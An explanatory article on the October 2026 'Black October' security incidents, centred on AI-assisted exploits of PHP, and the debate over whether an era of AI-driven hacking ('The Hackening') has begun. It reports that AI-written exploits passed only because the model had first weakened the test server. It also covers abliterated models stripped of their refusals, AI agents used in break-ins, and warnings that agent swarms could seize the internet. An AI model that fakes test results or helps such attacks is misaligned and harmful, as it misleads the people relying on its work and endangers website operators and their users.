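# "Black October" 2026, the PHP flaws and "The Hackening"

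## What happened in October 2026 and how it got its names

"Black October" is the name that security people and journalists gave to October 2026, for its run of serious software flaws, data breaches and thefts. The central event came on 21 October, when the maintainers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let a stranger take control of a web server. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. AI had helped researchers work out how to exploit the flaws. Much of the argument since then has been about how much AI also contributed to the month's other incidents, and whether October was one bad month or the first of many.

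### PHP and the vocabulary of a security flaw

A website sits on a server, a computer that sends pages to visitors' browsers on request. Some pages are fixed files, the same for everyone. PHP is a programming language used to build pages when they are requested. When a visitor posts a comment under an article, the browser sends the text to the server, where a PHP program stores it in a database and builds a new page that includes it. The visitor sees only the finished page. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026), published by the news site Axios, explains that PHP dates from the 1990s and that Wikipedia, WordPress blogs and many online shops still depend on it.

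*Black October Broke the Internet's Social Contract* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) points out that the 70% figure covers only websites whose server technology outsiders can identify. The figure measures how common PHP is on those sites, not how many sites attackers broke into.

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses the mistake to do harm. An exploit can come years after a vulnerability is found, as happened with PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed. Working exploits came only in 2026, when the security firm Calif built them with some help from AI.

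Those exploits allowed remote code execution, which means running one's own commands on someone else's computer over the network, without needing a password or an account. The mistake was in PHP itself rather than in any one program written in it, so an operator who updated WordPress was no safer until they had updated PHP too. Foster (2026) made this point in *Eternal Black October* and added, as some of the calmer commentators had stressed, that the attacker's commands run with the restricted permissions of the web server's process. Full control of the machine requires a second flaw that allows privilege escalation, which means turning limited access to a computer into complete access.

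A patch is a corrected version of the software. Once it is published, anyone can compare it with the old code and find the flaw. Researchers therefore usually follow a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainers privately, the maintainers prepare a patch, and everyone who knows agrees to stay silent until a set date. This period of silence is called the embargo. A flaw that attackers use before a fix is available is called a zero-day because defenders have had zero days to prepare. The PHP flaws may briefly have been zero-days, since Amazon reported attackers working on them as early as 17 October, four days before the patch, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

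Much of the month's news was about vulnerabilities and much of it was about attacks, and the coverage often ran the two together. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) is one of the few popular accounts to separate them. Each publicly disclosed vulnerability gets a CVE number, from "Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures", the public catalogue of such flaws. A rising count of CVEs means that people are finding and reporting more flaws. It doesn't follow that successful attacks are rising at the same rate. The two PHP flaws are CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, and security firms gave the pair a joint name, PHP2Shell. (A shell is the program through which a person types commands to a computer.)

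### A timeline of the second half of the month

On 20 October the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's upkeep, announced that a security release was coming the next day at 14:00 UTC. The release would fix two critical vulnerabilities, each scored 9.2 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. The foundation urged users to prepare and said it would release the patch sooner if details leaked or if there was evidence of active attacks.

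For most of a day, it was widely known that PHP had a serious flaw, but few people had the fix. Some operators closed their sites and waited. According to a list that Mowshowitz reproduced, the message board 4chan stopped accepting posts, the forum Something Awful shut, and the art site Fur Affinity and the bookmarking service Pinboard went offline. The Internet Archive, the largest public library of old web pages, was also briefly offline.

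The patch came out on 21 October, after the embargo had broken more than six hours early. Scribner counted dozens of websites in the United States, Britain and elsewhere that went offline briefly while their operators installed it. The Sentinel's *AI-Fueled ‘Black October’ Rips Through Global Cybersecurity Infrastructure* reported that government portals in France, Finland and the Netherlands were among them, and that the US National Security Agency had told organisations to update vulnerable systems or take them offline at once.

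PHP was not the only trouble that week. Hinchcliffe gave dates for four other disclosures:

- On 17 October a researcher reported that eight signing keys at eMudhra, an Indian company, were weak enough for an outsider to reconstruct. Such keys vouch for TLS certificates, the digital documents by which websites prove their identity to browsers.
- On 19 October the hosting company Zeabur described an intruder's access to 101 of the servers it managed.
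- On 21 October, the day of the PHP patch, a poisoned version of LiteLLM, a software package that connects applications to AI services, was on offer through official channels for about 104 minutes. This was a supply-chain attack, one that reaches many victims by tampering with something they all rely on.
- On 22 October another hosting company, Railway, estimated that up to 1.85% of its customers' workspaces, roughly 100,000, might have had secrets such as passwords exposed.

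*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a developer's blog post from 23 October, also lists flaws in the code-hosting software GitLab and in musl, a basic component of many Linux systems. It includes a set of Linux vulnerabilities that somebody posted in the wrong group chat before fixes were ready.

The three incidents that later broadened the story most became public about a week after the PHP patch. On 28 October, news broke that a hacktivist group had leaked the personal details of more than 41,000 employees of the US Department of Homeland Security, most of them in its immigration and border agencies. The same day, the security firm ESET described an attack on a Ukrainian manufacturer by hackers linked to Belarus, who had used a wiper, malicious software that destroys data. The theft from Binance, the giant cryptocurrency exchange, became public on 29 October. Early reports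 put the loss at up to $5.5 billion, which would make it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever if the figure held.

*Belarusian state hackers get on the data-wiping train* (Cimpanu, 2026), the 30 October issue of the security newsletter Risky Bulletin, covered all three, which may be part of why readers came to think of them together. It also covered an intrusion at the US Federal Election Commission, a cyberattack that took down Belgium's tax portal, and the use of the PHP flaws against firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks. The one-sentence summary of the newsletter's podcast episode from the same day, *Billions stolen in Binance hack* (Cimpanu, 2026), mentioned Binance, PHP, Belarus and Homeland Security.

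A news round-up groups events that were reported within the same few days, and only one of these three, the Binance theft, happened in October. The hackers took the Homeland Security data in August, by Cimpanu's account, and *Belarusian hackers increasingly acting as proxies for Russia amid war in Ukraine* (Antoniuk, 2026) dated the wiper attack to late May. Anyone who counts incidents to show how bad October was has to choose between the date of the attack and the date of the headline, and the two methods give rather different results.

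### How the name spread

The name "Black October" appeared in print the day after the patch. The earliest firmly dated use seems to be in Koebler (2026), *AI Is Changing Everything About Hacking. No One Knows What Happens Next*, which the technology site 404 Media published on 22 October at 14:23 UTC. At 18:01 UTC the same day, Scribner wrote in Axios that "cyber pros" were calling the series of attacks "Black October" because of their volume and the level of risk. That wording suggests that practitioners were already using the name, probably on social media, before either journalist wrote it down. It is unclear who coined it.

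The name spread quickly from there. On 23 October Pereira (2026) used it in the headline of *Black October*, an article on the Indian site Sify about governments taking their websites offline. The Sentinel, a regional newspaper in Assam, used it the same day and gave "Bloody October" as an alternative. By 24 October Hinchcliffe, an industry analyst, was writing of events "now called" Black October. His firm had already used the name in the title of a survival manual for companies, published on 22 October.

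On 27 October The Daily Dot reported that people in the tech industry were using the name on online forums, and pointed to a Reddit thread with more than 1,300 upvotes about the week's incidents. On 30 October, in the internet culture newsletter Today in Tabs, Foster credited the name to "computer knowers" and linked it to a Wikipedia article, "Black October (information security)".

The name "Black October" also stayed in use after the Binance theft and past the end of October. On 2 November, in *Black October is causing billions in damages per PER DAY*, Mark (2026) reported on a market-news blog that there had been 129 cyber incidents in the previous ten days, 21 of them serious enough to rank among the biggest of a normal year. Such a blog is a weak source for a damage estimate, so the figure of billions a day deserves little trust. The headline does show that the name was being used in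 November for something still under way.

The meaning of "Black October" had shifted by then. Lojo's *After Black October* (2026), a piece in the trade publication eSecurity Planet, used the name for the PHP episode, and on 27 October, two days before the Binance theft, it already treated that episode as something for security teams to clean up after. Scribner and Hinchcliffe used the name for the cluster of flaws and break-ins that came to light around 21 October. Foster used it for the whole month, including the Homeland Security leak, the Binance theft and hacks of the betting site Polymarket and the fan-fiction archive AO3. The claim that AI was behind "Black October" is fairly easy to defend if the name means two flaws in PHP, but much harder if it covers every theft and leak reported that month.

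### The worst month, or the worst day

The description of October as "probably the worst month in computer security history" comes from Foster, a well-read columnist, who then jokingly corrected it to the worst so far. He called his list of incidents a haphazard round-up of what had crossed his feeds. He was giving his impression and had not systematically compared October with earlier months.

A stronger claim, that 21 October was the worst single day in the history of cybersecurity, has no comparable source, and no security figure of note appears to have made it. The closest is an anonymous comment, in the Reddit thread that The Daily Dot covered, calling the previous 48 hours "the most serious (...) in the history of cyber security". The comment was about two days, nobody can check the writer's expertise, and others in the thread were openly sceptical.

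Scribner quoted two companies that used superlatives about the flaws, though not about the day. OpenAI, whose technology had helped to find them, called the discovery "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory". The security firm Wiz ranked the two flaws among the most severe vulnerabilities ever found in PHP, "and arguably in software history". Even one of the worst flaws ever found can do only modest damage if most people patch in time.

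### "The Hackening" and the points in dispute

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz published a post titled "The Hackening" on 23 October. He had picked up the phrase a week earlier at a small conference, where many people predicted that AI would make the internet severely hostile within six to twelve months. He took the events of October as a sign that this period had begun.

Others read the same month quite differently, and they part ways on five questions:

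- What did AI contribute? OpenAI's position was that, to its knowledge, AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did. One Reddit user answered that the flaws had been there for years and AI had only made them easier to find. Both can be true of PHP, and neither settles whether AI had any part in the other incidents.
- How much harm was done? Whittaker judged that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted", while Mark was writing of billions in damages every day.
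- Do the incidents share a cause? Hinchcliffe denied that they were one attack or one coordinated campaign. He did see a common condition behind them, in that finding and exploiting weaknesses is getting cheaper much faster than rebuilding trust is.
- Was October 2026 really a record, and by what measure: flaws disclosed, systems broken into, or money lost?
- Did it go on? Silcock asked on 23 October whether every week was going to look like this one, and only the weeks after October can answer that.

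## The view that a lasting period of AI-driven hacking has begun

Some people who followed that week's events expected many more weeks like it, and several of them called what they thought was coming "The Hackening". The phrase predates the PHP patch. People at the conference where Mowshowitz picked it up were using it for a future event that they expected advanced AI models and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to cause. Many of them expected it within 6 to 12 months, a period that ends between April and October 2027.

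Some at the conference feared that people would have to assume any phone connected to the internet was "rooted", meaning an intruder had full control of it. Such an intruder can read the phone's messages, copy its passwords and intercept the codes that banks send to confirm payments. Several attendees urged people to make general crisis preparations at home in case supply lines, power, water or the internet failed.

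The worry goes back at least to April, when Anthropic, a leading AI company, announced its Claude Mythos model and described the many previously unknown software flaws it had found. The next day an administrator of the online forum LessWrong posted *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, subtitled "Or, for that matter, anything else". The administrator thought the signs had been visible to anyone paying attention, since AI companies had trained their models on coding first and had put cybersecurity high on their lists of dangers.

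The 6-to-12-month estimate was already circulating before the conference. In a Financial Times article, *The AI cyber threat is already here*, Wilson (2026) recalled a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet in that time. People at the conference may have been repeating his figure, so the match is only weak evidence for the estimate.

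### The PHP flaws as the beginning

Mowshowitz headed his account of the PHP emergency "And So It Begins". He called PHP the biggest hack so far, though it was a flaw rather than a break-in, and he thought people were fortunate that attacks on it hadn't grown far larger. On 23 October he could cite little damage yet, so his case rested mainly on the danger of the flaw and the rush to fix it.

His most important claim is that "a lot more bugs are significant now", including old ones. The PHP bug that people had passed over in 2024 had been there for 14 years. Software projects leave many known bugs unfixed because using one in an attack would take more skilled work than anyone is likely to do. If AI does that work easily, the old judgments about which bugs matter are wrong, and attackers can do harm without finding new ones.

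One bug can also make another more serious. Foster made this point about privilege escalation flaws such as Fragnesia, which hadn't seemed that urgent in September. Once the PHP flaws gave strangers limited access to web servers, they could then use any unfixed flaw of that kind to take full control.

Mowshowitz compared the PHP emergency to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Programmers spent years fixing those programs, and little went wrong. He thought Y2K could have gone quite badly without that work, and that the same was true of PHP, except that "these days we are on rather tighter deadlines". The comparison is fair about the need for repair work, but Y2K was a single known mistake that would take effect on a known date, and nobody was trying to trigger it sooner.

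He also predicted that many websites would go down permanently. Staying online can take a lot of work, as it did for the Internet Archive that night. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said the staff saw attacks soon after the announcement, isolated the vulnerability, used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP, tested the fixes with simulated attacks run by AI models on their own machines, and then deployed them. A site whose owner lost interest years ago has nobody to do this. Several of the sites that closed for the PHP patch were small, including the history site Damn Interesting and a wiki that explains the web comic xkcd, but those closures were precautions, not the permanent losses he predicted.

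His advice to readers was milder than his forecast. He told them not to panic or cancel travel plans, but to do at least some basic preparation and get their own security in order, because this takes little effort and being caught unprepared would be a large mistake. People buy insurance for the same reason, and the reasoning holds even for someone who thinks the Hackening unlikely. Others went further, including John Gedmark, founder of the satellite company Astranis, who was among those discussing "air-gapped" local networks, which have no connection to the internet and would keep working without it.

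### What Mowshowitz wrote afterwards

"The Hackening" became a heading in Mowshowitz's weekly round-ups of AI news. In *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026), dated 29 October, he judged that there had been no major damage so far, and that most of the important hacks had come from red teamers, who attack a system to test it, and white hats, who report the flaws they find. "We are playing on borrowed time", he added. The hack that scared him most was by red teamers, who got into Anthropic's internal messaging on Slack through flaws in other companies' software.

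News of the Binance theft broke that same day. A week later, in *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called it the new biggest crypto hack and listed it under "The Hackening". That listing doesn't establish whether the thieves relied on AI. If they did, the borrowed time he described had run out almost as he wrote. Otherwise, the theft tells us little about his prediction.

By 19 November the heading covered still more. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted another rise in cyber incidents, most of them with assurances that no cyberattack was involved. The official explanations were that AI had overloaded a system or that hurried patching had crashed it. Mowshowitz's comment, "All good", was obviously sarcastic. But if those explanations are true, the outages are a harm caused by AI and rushed repairs, and they aren't evidence that attackers are winning.

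By 3 December the news was about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. The US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to newer methods. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) again told readers to take sensible precautions, which now included upgrading their cryptography. He also warned that AI would crack things in ways people hadn't anticipated. This warning extends the original claim well beyond neglected bugs in old programs, to anything a stronger model can break.

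### Others who expect it to get worse

The most common comparison was with the start of the pandemic. Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that it felt like "March 1, 2020 for Cyber" and asked whether internet lockdowns would come in a couple of months. On that date the coronavirus was already spreading in many countries, but most people in Europe and America were still living normally. Azhar (2026), in *The internet's Wuhan moment*, chose January 2020, when even fewer people had noticed the virus. Both meant that the problems seen so far were small compared with what would soon follow.

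In Azhar's account, the models' ability is what grows. Software flaws don't multiply as a virus does, with each case causing more cases. Anthropic held back Mythos in April as too dangerous to release widely, and on this account GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, had nearly caught up with it by August. GLM is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines.

Azhar also gave figures for how little time and labour attacks now take. One researcher using AI found the PHP flaws in a week, a task that the security firm Wiz thought would once have taken a world-class team months. (People had known of the bug since 2024, so "found" is a loose word here.) Microsoft reported that a Chinese group had used a swarm of AI agents to take control of cloud accounts in under three hours, making 2,900 login attempts a minute across more than 2,250 organisations. That is little more than one attempt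 a minute at each organisation. The case supports the claim that AI reduces the time and labour attacks take, but it has no bearing on how many old bugs remain, because trying logins doesn't require any flaw in old code.

In *The internet breaks*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) put more weight on who can attack. He cited a case described by security researchers at Unit 42, in which a hacker with little skill used DeepSeek V4, another Chinese open-weight model, to steal more than 5,200 student and staff records from an Indian public university. The hacker typed requests in clumsy everyday English and the AI agent did the rest, including drafting a plan for what to exploit next. Smith concluded that there is now "no barrier to cybercrime". A single break-in is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it does show that an unskilled person can now get into a poorly defended target.

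Smith and Azhar disagreed about open-weight models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users can "abliterate" them, which means altering them so that they stop refusing. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, reported that a company selling access to an "unrestricted AI" launched a cheaper version in the week of the PHP patch. Smith thought such models had opened hacking to everyone. Azhar thought they were not to blame yet, because there was plenty of evidence of attackers using closed models, which run only on their developers' computers. Attackers sometimes used Claude for the reasoning and cheaper models for the repetitive work. The distinction affects how long the trouble lasts, because a company can cut off a customer who misuses a closed model, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

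The economist Paul Krugman adopted Mowshowitz's name for the period in *Hack Apocalypse Now* (Krugman, 2026). He said he was no technologist, and asked what a safer internet would cost. Azhar expected the internet to become safer but less open, a set of partly closed domains that outsiders could enter only with difficulty. Krugman compared these to gated communities. He estimated the gain from the open internet at around 10% of GDP, using rough calculations he didn't show, and thought closed domains would give up only part of it in the long run. He worried more about the next few years, because the economy has shed the travel agents and offices that did the same jobs before the open web and can't bring them back quickly.

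People in the security industry made similar forecasts. Jason Clinton, who leads cybersecurity at Anthropic, wrote the day after the patch that things would "get a lot worse before they get better". Matthew Prince, who runs the network company Cloudflare, expected every week for a couple of years to "feel like the sky is falling". Jeremie Harris, founder of Gladstone AI, saw a decent chance that the internet "ceases to exist as such, at least for a time". Seven cybersecurity professionals told Reuters that newly uncovered flaws would almost certainly cause more disruption like that week's.

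Even before the PHP news, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had called the whole internet "dry tinder" that hadn't burned only because teenagers hadn't found the matches. Heer (2026) repeated the remark in *A.I. Has Made It Easy to Brute Force the Internet*. He expected many more such weeks but hoped they would lead to more secure systems. Foster was more pessimistic in *Eternal Black October*, writing that October was when people first faced the possibility that "the computer is broken forever". He linked to an Atlantic article that dated the start of an AI hacking apocalypse to the night before. His title seems to play on "Eternal September", the name for the flood of new internet users that began in September 1993 and never stopped.

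These sources are less independent than they seem. Smith and Krugman both referred readers to Mowshowitz, and both borrowed from Azhar. The unnamed expert Krugman quoted about the sky falling is Prince, whom Azhar had already quoted. Prince's company sells protection against attacks, which gives him a commercial interest but doesn't make him wrong. The seven professionals in the Reuters report are probably the best evidence of what people in the field expected. They predicted more disruption, which is much less severe than an unusable internet.

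### The argument step by step

Smith came closest to setting the argument out in order. With Mowshowitz's point about old bugs and Krugman's about patches added, it runs like this:

1. AI has made it cheap to find flaws in software and to turn them into working exploits.
2. The software in use, much of it old, holds a large stock of flaws, including many that people knew about and ignored.
3. Defenders install fixes more slowly than attackers can exploit the flaws.
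4. So attacks will keep rising until defenders have fixed most of the stock or replaced the software.

Making flaws easier to find helps defenders as well as attackers. A maintainer can run the same model over the same code, and in the week of the patch OpenAI announced a global effort to do roughly that. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that patching is slow. Krugman pointed out that a patch can even make things worse for a while, because attackers can study it and target everyone who hasn't installed it. Costin Raiu, co-founder of the security firm TLP:Black, told Reuters that the next step would be the "mass compromise of every vulnerable web server on the internet".

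Suppose a site takes 30 days to install a fix. If attackers need 25 days to build an exploit from the patch, the site is exposed for 5 days. If AI cuts their work to one day, it is exposed for 29. Cutting that day to an hour adds less than a day of exposure, so attackers have almost nothing more to gain from better AI at this step. Defenders can still gain by patching faster, since a site that installs the fix in 10 days is exposed for only 9. After October, the speed of patching may therefore matter more than the next AI model. In mid-November, Sabin (2026) still focused on the attackers' speed, reporting in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* that widely available tools were breaching corporate networks within hours and overwhelming defenders.

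The stock of flaws is harder to estimate. If it never grew, rapid discovery would eventually use it up, and the Hackening would end by itself. But repairs can add flaws. Foster noted that a serious flaw in a widely used Google compression library may have come from the fix for an earlier one. Stronger models will also find ways to exploit bugs that look harmless today. But AI may also make it practical to replace old code altogether. Mowshowitz reported in November that the networking company Cisco planned to have a two-person team rewrite 98% of its old code within two years, with four weeks for the lead to show that it could be done. If such projects work, the stock could shrink much faster than the pessimists assume.

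Even if all three premises hold, attacks will keep rising only if attackers have a reason to mount more. Mowshowitz praised GMO, a company that refused to pay a huge ransom, and if most victims did the same, cheap attacks would earn attackers less. The premises also support the claim that attacks will keep rising much better than the claim that the internet will stop working. Robert Lee, who heads the security firm Dragos, told Wilson that the situation is "not as bad as people want to imagine" but worse than most people realise, which is compatible with every step of the argument.

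### What would count against it

The events of October and the weeks after it bear on each step.

| Claim | What tests it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes finding and exploiting flaws cheap | How researchers exploited the PHP flaws; whether AI had a part in the month's other flaws, the Binance theft, the Homeland Security leak and the Belarusian attack | Skilled people did the hard part, or attackers got in by old methods such as stolen passwords |
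| Old software holds a large stock of flaws | The month's other flaws, and how the number disclosed compares with earlier months | Reports of serious flaws soon tail off although the models keep improving |
| Patching is slower than attacking | How many servers attackers took over through the PHP flaws | Most sites installed the fix before anyone attacked them |
| Attacks will keep rising | How October compares with earlier months, and what happened in November and December | Successful attacks fall back to their old level although the models keep improving |

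The conference prediction also has a deadline. If people still bank and shop on their phones in October 2027 much as they do now, the internet will not have become severely hostile in the sense meant. Mowshowitz (2026), writing about forecasts of superintelligent AI in *AI #194*, argued that forecasters who give an event a real chance should lose some, but not all, of their credibility when it doesn't happen on time. That seems fair for someone who has stated a probability. But he wrote that the people at the conference "predicted" and gave no odds for them, which makes a miss harder to score.

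The Y2K comparison could make the claim that the Hackening has begun impossible to disprove, because any quiet month can be credited to defenders' hard work. But some servers will have kept running the old version of PHP for weeks after 21 October, and what happened to them can test the claim. If attackers took over most of them, Mowshowitz was right that hard work prevented a disaster, but if attackers mostly left them alone, the danger was smaller than he thought.

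## The views that a disaster was averted or that the alarm was exaggerated

Six weeks after the patch, security professionals still disagreed about whether the PHP flaws had been an emergency. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, published on the trade site TechTarget, whether the profession had overreacted to PHP2Shell and the other flaws that AI had uncovered.

Almost everyone agrees that the mass hacking many people feared on 21 October didn't happen that week. Some think the danger was real and defenders contained it, while others think the warnings were greatly exaggerated. When the next such flaw appears, the first group would want to repeat the whole effort, while the second might wait for a working exploit before closing a site.

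### The case that defenders contained the danger

Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, compared the PHP flaws to an unexploded bomb. Slashdot's *Zoe Kleinman* (2026) reproduced part of her article the day after the patch. She wrote that she had never seen such a dramatic and global response to a cyber event that hadn't happened yet. Large web companies had counted millions of attempts to use the flaws, but she knew of none that had worked. One researcher told her he had stayed up all night trying to exploit the flaws as an experiment and was finding it very difficult.

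Kleinman pointed out that criminals might already have succeeded without their victims noticing. Some experts in her article were more confident. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University, told BBC radio that people working with a large AI company had found the problem, spent months solving it and got everybody ready. But some sites were not ready, and closed on the eve of the patch because they had no fix.

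Whittaker made the fullest case on 30 October. He admitted that he had expected a first wave of mass hacks himself. He gave much of the credit for its absence to coordinated disclosure, which gave the biggest web hosts fixes before the public release. Because a hosting company runs servers for many customers, its update can protect thousands of sites whose owners have never heard of the flaw.

Whittaker judged that the embargo "largely held", although it broke more than six hours early. Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, counted about ten weeks of secrecy from early August, and six hours is less than half a percent of that. The big hosts had most of the benefit by the time the embargo broke, but a small site waiting for the public release had only those last hours, which it lost.

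OpenAI's claim that, to its knowledge, AI found the flaws before attackers did points to a more general hope: the AI that finds flaws can also let defenders fix them first. The argument has four steps:

1. AI companies and the researchers they work with get the strongest models before most attackers do.
2. They use those models to find serious flaws first, and tell the maintainers privately.
3. The maintainers write a fix.
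4. The fix reaches most users before attackers have a working exploit.

If all four steps hold, better AI makes old software safer, because the flaws will be gone by the time attackers get the same models. Scribner noted that defenders and AI companies had already been working to secure some of the obscure software that the internet depends on.

PHP fits the first step only loosely. Mowshowitz quoted Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard, whose team heard on a Friday that something was coming in PHP. That night they found the same issue by giving a leading model a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Knowing where to look must have helped a great deal. Still, an attacker with a similar model could have run the same search, so the defenders' lead may have been quite small.

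The second step also needs some adjustment, because researchers had known about the bugs since 2024. The exploit built in the later work helped defence by showing that someone could really use the bugs, which got the maintainers to treat them as urgent.

Writing the fix was slow. By Pearlman's account, it changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. Whittaker noted that the PHP Foundation was getting more bug reports while its number of contributors stayed about the same. The foundation's director told Reuters that it had one full-time staff member. If AI speeds up finding flaws but not repairing them, reports will pile up waiting for fixes.

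### The Internet Archive's repair

The Internet Archive's overnight repair is the best example of AI helping defenders catch up. Maintainers normally write fixes only for recent versions of PHP, so anyone on an older version, like the Archive, has to adapt the fix, which is called backporting. This is tedious and easy to get wrong because the surrounding code may differ in many small ways.

It's also the kind of work that current AI models should be good at, because the fault is known and the staff can check the result by attacking the repaired program. The Archive's staff used AI for both parts. They also strengthened the site's web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the server. Brewster Kahle, the Archive's founder, posted his account 21 hours after the Archive announced it was offline, and by then the site was running again.

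Kahle's account is only a few lines long, and he was thanking his staff rather than documenting an experiment. He wrote that they "soon saw attacks", but didn't say whether any of them could have worked on the Archive's servers. He also thought that without such efforts across many organisations there "could have been no lights, no traffic signals", which seems a stretch for a flaw in a language that mostly runs websites. The modest reading is that AI helped a competent team do a night's work, and that without it the site might have been offline for longer.

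### What this view concedes

Whittaker conceded that luck played a part. The bugs were hard to exploit, and he thought this had probably held back most attackers. That difficulty, rather than early patching, could explain why there were so few attacks. If so, most unpatched sites should have been fine too, whereas attackers should have broken into many of them if patching was what kept sites safe.

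In the first days, the difficulty of exploiting the flaws seems to have protected services more than patching did. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cites a count showing that the great majority of internet-facing PHP services were running affected versions the day after the patch, yet dozens of experts told Greig that no attack had succeeded. Patching would matter more later, once attackers had better exploits and fewer services were still vulnerable.

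Whittaker also accepted Amazon's report of early activity, and concluded that some highly skilled attackers had got a head start by either stealing details of the bugs or finding them independently. Either possibility weakens the hopeful argument. Theft would mean that bugs are hard to keep secret when many people must prepare a fix, and independent discovery would undercut OpenAI's claim to have been first.

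Those who think a lasting change has begun don't really dispute this account of the PHP flaws, and Mowshowitz's comparison with Y2K already credits the defenders. But they doubt that defenders can keep doing this. A team that needs ten weeks for a flaw of this size, and handles one at a time, can fix about five in a year. Separate projects can work in parallel, which helps a lot, but they rely on many of the same hosting companies and outside researchers to test and distribute fixes.

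Each of those repairs would also bring back a problem that Alan Woodward, a professor at Surrey University, described to Kleinman. Users need a warning so they can prepare, but a public warning reaches attackers at the same time. The faster attackers can act on a hint, the more harm the warning does. Whittaker wouldn't disagree with much of this. He called the two bugs a warning about the countless others in aging software, and said defenders might not be as lucky next time.

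### The case that the alarm outran the facts

Elias Taylor (2026) thought people had misjudged the danger from the start. In *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, published on the day of the patch, he accepted that the bug "really does matter" but denied that it was easy to exploit. He compared it with Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, and Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a logging tool, which both took very little effort to exploit. Automated attacks on both were spreading almost as soon as the news was out, even though people had to write them by hand.

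Ten hours after the PHP flaws became public, Taylor could find no public exploit that worked against an ordinary PHP installation, even though much of the software world was examining the flaws, often with AI. This is a good argument against the idea that AI has made skill unnecessary. If it had, attacks on PHP should have appeared faster than attacks through Log4Shell did. But Taylor could only test published exploits. Calif had a working exploit, and a criminal who builds one has good reason to keep it private.

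Taylor also found that many of the thousands of exploits published on the code-sharing site GitHub worked only because the AI model that wrote them had first put a serious weakness into the test server. He compared this to handing a younger brother an unplugged game controller. He thought the same mistake kept appearing because so many people had left the judgment to the same few models. Taylor told readers to test the exploits by hand on a fresh server instead of asking an AI model to do it.

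So AI may have added to the alarm by producing fake evidence for it. A count of the exploits on GitHub that day would have been frightening but would have meant very little. Spencer McIntyre, who directs exploit development at the security firm VulnCheck, told Greig that many of the exploits he saw in use were "garbage and nonfunctional". A model that cheats when it tests an attack might also cheat when it tests a repair, which is a good reason for a person to check work like the Internet Archive's.

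Two days after the patch, Luitjes (2026), a freelance developer and security worker, tried to explain in *I want my Wednesday back* why mass attacks hadn't started. The best public exploit he could find depended on details of the target that an outsider usually can't see, including the exact PHP build and the server's setup. He supposed that an attacker would try the 50 most popular builds against 1,000 possible setups, at ten seconds an attempt. Those 50,000 attempts would take nearly six days, and on a busy site each combination would need several tries. The owner would probably notice, because much of this would overload the site.

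Luitjes qualified his estimate by saying that he wasn't an exploit developer and would look foolish if mass attacks began as he published. He also thought that small, quiet sites with standard settings were at more risk than busy ones. This somewhat weakens his side's case, since small sites are often the slowest to install a fix.

Part of the confusion arose because companies used the word "exploitation" to mean different things. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert at the firm Expel, told Greig that some seemed to mean targeted attacks by skilled and probably state-backed hackers, while others were logging every attempt to use a broken public exploit. He himself had seen companies logging failed attempts. If that was typical, the millions of attempts that Kleinman mentioned are evidence of how many people were trying to exploit the flaws, but tell us almost nothing about how many sites were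 in danger.

Some people who doubted the worst forecasts still thought others should stay alert. PwnDefend's *How likely is successful mass exploitation of PHP2SHELL?* (2026), a practitioner's post from the day of the patch, called the situation a high alert but not one of active exploitation. The post distinguished the number of servers running PHP, which was obviously in the millions, from how reliably one exploit would work across so many different setups. Much of the alarming coverage addressed only the number of servers.

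### Whether closing sites was overkill

Foster reported that some people thought it overkill to take sites down when there was no real working exploit, and he linked to Taylor's post. The post doesn't discuss the closures, but the argument follows fairly naturally from it.

Operators had to decide whether to close their sites before anyone could know how severe the attack would be. Suppose closing a shop's site for half a day costs $500 in lost sales, and a break-in would cost $100,000. Closing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in during that half day is above 1 in 200. Taylor's evidence suggests that the real chance was well below this for most sites. But the operator of a hobby forum loses almost nothing by closing it, so even a tiny risk can justify doing so, whereas closing a government portal that people need that day does much more harm. Official advice made some allowance for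 this. Scribner reported that operators were warned to take their sites down if they didn't have time to patch.

The closures were also useful as practice. The podcast Security Now titled its episode on the subject *A Strategic Plug Pull* (TWiT, 2026) and described the week as a "patch-and-panic fire drill". A drill is worth some lost hours even when there is no real emergency, but repeated drills do harm if people stop responding to warnings.

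Sceptics also noted that the flaws give an attacker only restricted permissions. But those permissions usually cover the site's own database, which may be all a thief wants, and some attackers soon got past the restrictions. Foster cited a report by the security firm Dream on an AI-assisted, apparently Chinese campaign that combined the PHP flaws with Fragnesia to take full control of 25 servers. Sceptics can fairly answer that 25 is a tiny fraction of the millions of servers that run PHP.

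### Who gains from the alarm

Luitjes blamed "AI security vendors" for the message that everyone had to patch within 15 minutes. Security companies benefit when customers are frightened, and AI companies benefit when people believe their models are powerful. OpenAI and the security firm Wiz had both used superlatives about the PHP flaws.

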